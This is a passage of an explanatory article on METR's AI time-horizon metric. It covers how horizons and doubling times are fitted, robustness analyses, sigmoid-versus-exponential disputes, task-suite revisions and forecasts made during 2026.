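No method can reliably predict a sharp bend from a curve that shows no trace of it, because curves with and without the bend fit the data equally well. A forecaster needs information besides the curve. In the ten-step example, accuracy per step would reveal the coming rise while the task score was still zero. Hu and colleagues' network uses the shapes of other training runs, and did well even on 13 tasks that they had left out of its training.

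Du and colleagues found that exam scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2. A developer who knows this threshold can use a loss curve to estimate when a new model will reach it, even if all the new models so far score at chance. The threshold is only known to carry over between models with the same training text, tokenizer and design. Finding it requires training a model past it, so it is unknown for tasks that no model has begun to solve.

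## The time-horizon trend

A fixed benchmark stops separating models once they can do nearly all of its tasks, because scores cannot exceed 100%. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no such ceiling. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a given rate, usually 50%. If the horizon is two hours, those tasks take people two hours, but the AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) usually finishes them several times faster.

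### Two fits, one after the other

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled people to make timed attempts at most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Each model makes several attempts at every task.

A logistic curve relates the model's success rate p to the human time t:

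p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at rate p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

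The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

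The trend comes from a separate regression. It treats each leading model's h as a known quantity and fits a straight line to its logarithm against the release date d:

log h = a + b·d.

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is (ln 2)/b. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of around seven months over the previous six years. This regression doesn't directly account for the uncertainty in each horizon or in the human times used to estimate it.

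### The range of the tasks and the range of the trend

The tasks in the suite take from one second to a little over 20 hours, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude that limits which horizons METR can measure. As with any trend over time, the range that supports the exponential trend is the growth in the time horizon itself, not the range of task lengths. A line that doubles every 196 days rises about 2,400-fold, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

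This range is wide compared with most in this subject, but its points are unevenly spread. About 2.3 of its decades come before GPT-4, where only three models support the line. The more recent and more disputed slopes cover a narrower range. The horizon grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, which is 1.8 decades.

A single model's horizon depends on an even smaller part of the task range. Estimating it well requires many shorter tasks that the model usually completes and many longer ones that it usually fails. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models usually failed.

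### How firm is one horizon?

In a March 2026 analysis, METR examined how much its results would change under other reasonable analytic choices. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, in roughly 80 families. Confidence intervals, calculated by resampling families, tasks and attempts, often extended a factor of two in each direction. The analysis concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore closest to the upper end of the suite. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 1.1 orders of magnitude.

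The table shows approximately what each alternative does to the 12-hour figure. Some of the percentages behind it are for recent models in general.

| Analysis | 50% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 |
| Other success curves, lowest result | 8 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 |
| Rough correction for noise in task lengths | 8, but anywhere from 5 to 12 is possible |

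The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a logistic curve with a β of 1 puts the chance of failing a one-minute task at 1 in 721, so even one failure counts heavily against that curve. If β is 0.6, the chance is 1 in 53. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is 9 hours with a β of 1 and 16 hours with a β of 0.6.

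METR demonstrated the effect by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Until early March 2026, the fitting program exaggerated the same problem by mistakenly penalising steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

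A logistic curve with a single slope β, shared by all models, predicted held-out task families better than the other curves tried. This suggests the suite has too few tasks to reliably estimate a separate β for each model.

Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by about 40%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks designed to take an expert about eight hours each. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while its predecessor had never solved it. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The drop is therefore more likely to come from the large effect of a few long tasks on the estimate than from training on the public tasks. For most other models, the exclusion changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%.

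Noise in the human times may inflate the horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because tasks with upward errors are more likely to rank among the longest. To estimate this bias, the analysis added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This lowered the horizon by around 30%, but the result is another extrapolation outside the data, and the analysis could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

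Nearly all of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and all give values inside or close to the stated interval. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

### A sigmoid through the same points

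Three months before that notice, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling γ:

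h = γ/(1 + e^(−k(d − d₀))).

Growth is fastest at the inflection point d₀, where the horizon is half the ceiling. The sigmoid fit put d₀ at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes respectively.

This comparison favours the sigmoid because of how it measures errors. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR's regression minimises squared error in its logarithm. Consider two misses:

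| | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 20% too much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) | 1,197 | 0.006 |
| Predicting twice too much for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 29 | 0.091 |

The 20% miss counts about 40 times as much as the twofold miss in a fit in minutes, but the twofold miss counts about 14 times as much in a fit in logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 56 to 173 minutes, or about half an order of magnitude. An exponential, a straight line and the middle of a sigmoid all look similar over a range that short.

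The sigmoid fits the earlier models badly, but the squared error in minutes barely reflects this. A sigmoid with that inflection point that passes near the 2025 measurements gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly ten seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve's value is too low by a factor of about 30, but this adds no more to the total squared error than missing the 173-minute horizon by 3%.

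Measuring errors in logarithms suits these data better, because the uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Both span about a factor of two in each direction, but in minutes the second is over 40 times as wide as the first. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the points that are least certain in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that scoring both curves in minutes is unfair to an exponential fitted to logarithms. They also say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

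METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend. It had seen no sign of growth slowing, and the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". A low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later fit equally well, as with the early part of an S-shaped benchmark curve. When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below its initial exponential. The gap reaches a factor of two, the size of a typical error on one model, only when the horizon is at half its ceiling.

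That is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, including the one implied by the June 2025 inflection point, but not to believe there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues are right that these data can't exclude a plateau that begins shortly after the last measurement.

### What happened to the ceiling

A sigmoid with a definite ceiling can be tested against later models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its measurements, lists the original estimates alongside the new ones. The original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The inflection point falls between their release dates, so the curve should reach half its ceiling at around 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at around 200.

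Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the original tasks, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes did not rule out the sigmoid's ceiling of 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 did rule it out, with a time horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes) and an interval that starts at 318 minutes. None of the objections to the 12-hour figure lowers it to 200 minutes. Restricting the suite to private tasks gives 431 minutes, and the largest correction for noise that METR considered possible gives 288.

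Ge and colleagues also proposed a curve that levels off later. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The product can look exponential for years if reasoning starts to improve quickly as the basic abilities level off. On this view, the trend stays straight on a log scale only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

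Their fit put the inflection point for basic abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling line until about July 2026, when that line reached roughly five hours. The reasoning component is half complete at its inflection point, so the horizon could do little more than double after that, to perhaps ten hours. By February, the point estimate for Opus 4.6 was above this limit, though its confidence interval included the limit. The figures METR published in November were about four times higher.

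Those results count against two particular plateaus, but they don't rule out a later one. A sigmoid refitted to the longer record will have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, and the new ceiling will be about as uncertain as the old one. The results also don't rule out the idea that progress comes in waves, because that idea doesn't specify when the next wave will come.

### The same models on different tasks

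The January revision showed that the slope depends on the tasks as well as the models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and the rest were estimates.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) |
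|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The agreement in the top row is partly due to shared data. METR could not rerun the models from before 2023, so both lines use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and those points influence the slope most.

For the later periods, the doubling time fell by about a fifth. The new trend used fewer models, but the estimates for individual models also changed. The original GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The gap between them therefore grew from 5.7 doublings on the old suite to 6.5 on the new one. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considered the new suite better and accepted a small change in what the trend measures.

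Changes like this directly affect forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They did so partly because of METR's new suite and partly because new models stayed on the fast trend. A doubling time of 5.5 months means 4.5-fold growth over a year, while one of 4 months means eightfold growth.

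### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision addressed the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

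The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026) relays figures from the news site The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to these figures, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or about half the doubling time announced in 2025. It falls between the January suite's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

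Longer tasks fix the most serious fault of the old suite, because a horizon of 40 hours can't be measured with tasks no longer than 30 hours. But human times are harder to obtain for longer tasks, because paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive and some of the experts will fail. If most of the new task lengths are estimates, as 26 of the 31 longest were in January, the errors will be largest in the part of the range that now determines the leading models' horizons.

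METR also tested robustness more broadly by giving models work that a program cannot score. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a computer can check the result. The 3.6-month doubling therefore describes checkable tasks, and these exercises do not measure how fast models are improving at other tasks.

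Critics also question whether the trend holds for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The doubling time could still be the same if these ratios stayed constant. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would mean a different slope if it lasted. At METR's pace, four months covers little more than one doubling, or a third of an order of magnitude, so the data on internal use can't yet establish a slope. Naam also derives his benchmark figures from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities, so they are not direct METR measurements.

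### A break, a curve or a change of tasks

The doubling times may be shorter because progress switched to a faster rate at some point, because it has been speeding up gradually, or because of the tasks used to measure it.

Remeasurement explains part of the change but not most of it. Even on the old suite, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024. The research group Epoch AI tested several other measures for a break in trend and found acceleration on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

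The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

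A model family that improved at a steady rate would cross the flat stretch quickly, so the trend would seem to speed up. The leading models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which fits the start of the faster trend. Growth should then have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, but it did not, and Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours by the end of 2025. Uneven difficulty may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but it makes the continued growth since then more impressive.

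The remaining possibilities are a break in the trend or a gradual curve, and estimates for separate years look gradual. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Each annual figure rests on few models and roughly tenfold growth or less, so the sequence is suggestive at best.

Someone looking at a plot of log h could reasonably draw either a parabola or two straight segments. Suppose the doubling time was exactly 210 days from 2019 to the end of 2023 and 100 days in 2024 and 2025. A parabola fitted to log h over those seven years differs from the two segments by a factor of 1.27 on average and never by more than 1.75. The uncertainty interval for a single model is typically a factor of two each way, and few models date from the early years.

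The choice between the parabola and the broken line makes little difference to short forecasts. If both continue for another three years, they stay within a factor of 1.7 of each other. By the fifth year the parabola is four times higher, and the gap then widens quickly.

Knowing the cause of a change in the trend would help more than fitting its shape. The spread of reasoning models from late 2024 could have produced a break around then. More recently, AI may have begun to speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An AI-driven speedup this recent can't explain a change that began in 2024, but it is a reason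 to expect another upward bend, which a line fitted to past horizons would not predict.

### A forecast made in January 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. In mid-January, Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

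The next table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025 and extends each of METR's three January slopes by 13 months.

| Slope | Doubling time (days) | Horizon at the end of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 22 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 44 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 120 |

The forecasts differ more than fivefold after little more than a year, entirely because the fits start at different dates. Cotra's median corresponds to a doubling time of about 184 days, and her 80th percentile to about 137 days. In her central range, she therefore gave most weight to the long-run slope.

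Opus 4.6 was released in February with a time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because the interval around it was wide. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In March she called her January forecast much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

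By November, the reported horizon was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it equals the 80th percentile of her January forecast and is less than half of her March guess. The slope since 2023 came closest to this value, while the one since 2024 was too steep. But a twofold error, which was ordinary for the old task suite, would put the true value anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. METR had also changed the tasks in the meantime. The result favours a steeper slope than the one since 2019, but it is too uncertain to show much more.

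Cotra also doubts whether the measure keeps its meaning for very long tasks. Several people can share a month-long project because a manager can split it into smaller pieces, but they can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, where each step depends on the last. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a week or two, an agent that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might be able to handle projects of almost any length. Measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. She thinks splitting projects up this way probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project well may itself take two months, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

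### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

The human times affect every point on the plot, so errors in them might undermine the whole trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this at the end of November. METR's method treats the average time of the successful attempts as exact. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, tasks that nobody had completed, and the uncertainty when few people had attempted a task.

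| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in human times included | Intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Failed human attempts considered | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| All times wrong by as much as people typically differ | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any variation tested | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

The doubling time is so much steadier because an error shared by all tasks cancels out of it. Suppose every task really takes c times as long as recorded. The logistic curve depends only on the ratio t/h, so multiplying every t by c and every h by c leaves the fit unchanged. Each point on the trend then moves from log h to

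log(c·h) = log h + log c.

The line shifts up by log c and keeps its slope. Similarly, a constant bias in IsoFLOP fits shifts the line but doesn't change its slope.

An error that varies somewhat between models still has little effect on the doubling time if the trend covers enough growth. Suppose accounting for failed attempts raised the earliest model's horizon by 28% and the latest model's by 47%. The ratio between them would grow by 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. Over the 11 doublings between 2019 and early 2025, that would shorten the doubling time by about 2%.

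A shift in level still matters for forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date at which the trend reaches any given horizon by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months at the November pace. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by less than that for the first 12 doublings and by more afterwards.

The slope is vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. Suppose the true time is proportional to t^q instead of t. The same substitution then gives

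log h_true = q·log h + constant,

so the slope is multiplied by q and the doubling time divided by it. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible source of such an error, which the public data are not sufficient to test. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a person of fixed ability would need.

For example, suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but a task recorded as 10 hours would take the person who did the short tasks 20 hours, with the error growing smoothly in between. Then q is log 1,200 / log 600, or 1.11, and a doubling time of 196 days becomes 177. If the times for long tasks were overestimated instead, the corrected doubling time would be longer. Checking either possibility would require data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release.
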